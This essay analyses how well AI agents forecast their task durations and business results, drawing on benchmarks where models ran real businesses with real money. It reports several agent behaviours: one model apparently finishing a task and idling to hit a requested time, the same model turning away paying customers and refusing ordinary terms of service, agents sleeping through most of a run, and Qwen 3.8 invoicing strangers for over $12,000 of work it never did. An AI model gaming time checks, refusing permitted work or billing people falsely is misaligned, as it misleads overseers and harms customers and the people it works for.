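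Agents tend to overestimate how long their own tasks will take. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), models expected tasks to take four to seven times as long as they actually took, predicting minutes for work that took seconds. The most likely reason is that they were recalling how long such work takes people. If so, their general knowledge about the task was quite good, but it applied to people rather than models. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that much newer agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, still mostly overestimate their running time.

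The researchers also told agents how long to work, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra typically missed the requested time by a factor of 1.2, and Fable 5.1 by a factor of 2.9. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked about 12 times as long and Fable about twice as long, so Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed. In 14 of 158 runs that the researchers reviewed, Astra appeared to finish the task and then waited. An agent that had forecast an hour's work could make its forecast accurate in the same way, so accurate finishing times alone would not show that it can predict how long its work takes.

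### Fifteen real businesses

Agents that run businesses with real money must make forecasts like these themselves or act without them. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench, December 2026), three models each devised and ran five businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a browser and a way to take payments. The agents could not approach strangers and had to deliver within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money.

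| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18, $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95, $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130, $311 |

Fable's sales included same-day funeral programmes and energy reports for building permits. If the losses are net of sales, its five businesses spent about $1,700 to bring in $698. Astra came first without selling anything. Faisal quotes Andon Labs as saying that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy."

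If Astra made that calculation without being asked, it forecast its own results and acted on the forecast. A benchmark that demands a forecast every week can't demonstrate that an agent does this on its own initiative. This wouldn't show that the forecast was good, since a rule of never spending anything, which requires no forecast, would have beaten Astra by $89 per business.

Astra spent an average of $65 per business on advertising, which could have tested demand cheaply but would have given little evidence about any one business. Fable made sales from 1.7 per cent of the clicks on its advertisements. If clicks cost $2 each, $65 buys 32, and a business with the same conversion rate would have a 58 per cent chance of selling nothing. The chance that five such businesses would all sell nothing is only about 6 per cent, so Astra's combined results might have justified some pessimism.

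Some people did want to buy, but according to Faisal, Astra turned away paying customers because it read the 24-hour delivery rule too literally. It also wouldn't agree to websites' terms of service for its businesses, and it asked people for help 21 times. This looks more like caution than the result of a profit calculation. If an agent forecasts that its business can't make money and then turns customers away, its own behavior helps make the forecast come true.

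Fable's losses don't prove that inaction was the best policy either. Faisal puts the typical conversion rate for a business run by people at about 4 per cent. At that rate, and with the same spending, Fable's revenue would have been about $1,640, and its average loss would have fallen from $203 to around $14, ignoring the cost of serving the extra customers. So advertising could be profitable in this market even though it wasn't for Fable. An agent needs to know whether the problem is the market or its own selling, because it can improve its sales page but not the public's interest in funeral programmes.

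Astra is not the only agent to have been idle. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue. Almost every agent had chosen to sleep for most of that time, one of them for more than 40 hours straight. Some may have concluded that further effort wouldn't make money, but they may also have run out of ideas. Qwen 3.8 wasn't idle, but it sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done, which suggests it didn't have a realistic forecast of who would pay.

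More runs would help, because one funeral-programme business accounts for half of Fable's total loss. Also, 77 hours before Christmas is too short for a new company to earn back its starting costs. But even a hundred runs wouldn't provide a known rule for how customers behave, which the flight task and CEO-Bench have. Without one, nobody can look up what Astra's shops would have earned with Fable's advertising budget.

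An examiner could roughly test an agent's forecasts by taking the spending decision away from it. Before launch, each agent would forecast its revenue with $65 of advertising and with $300, and say which amount it would choose. The examiner would then pick one of the two budgets at random. Over enough businesses, the results would show whether the agent's forecasts were right for both budgets, including the one it would have avoided. An agent that forecasts no revenue from either budget would lose its advantage in any market where the larger one pays off.
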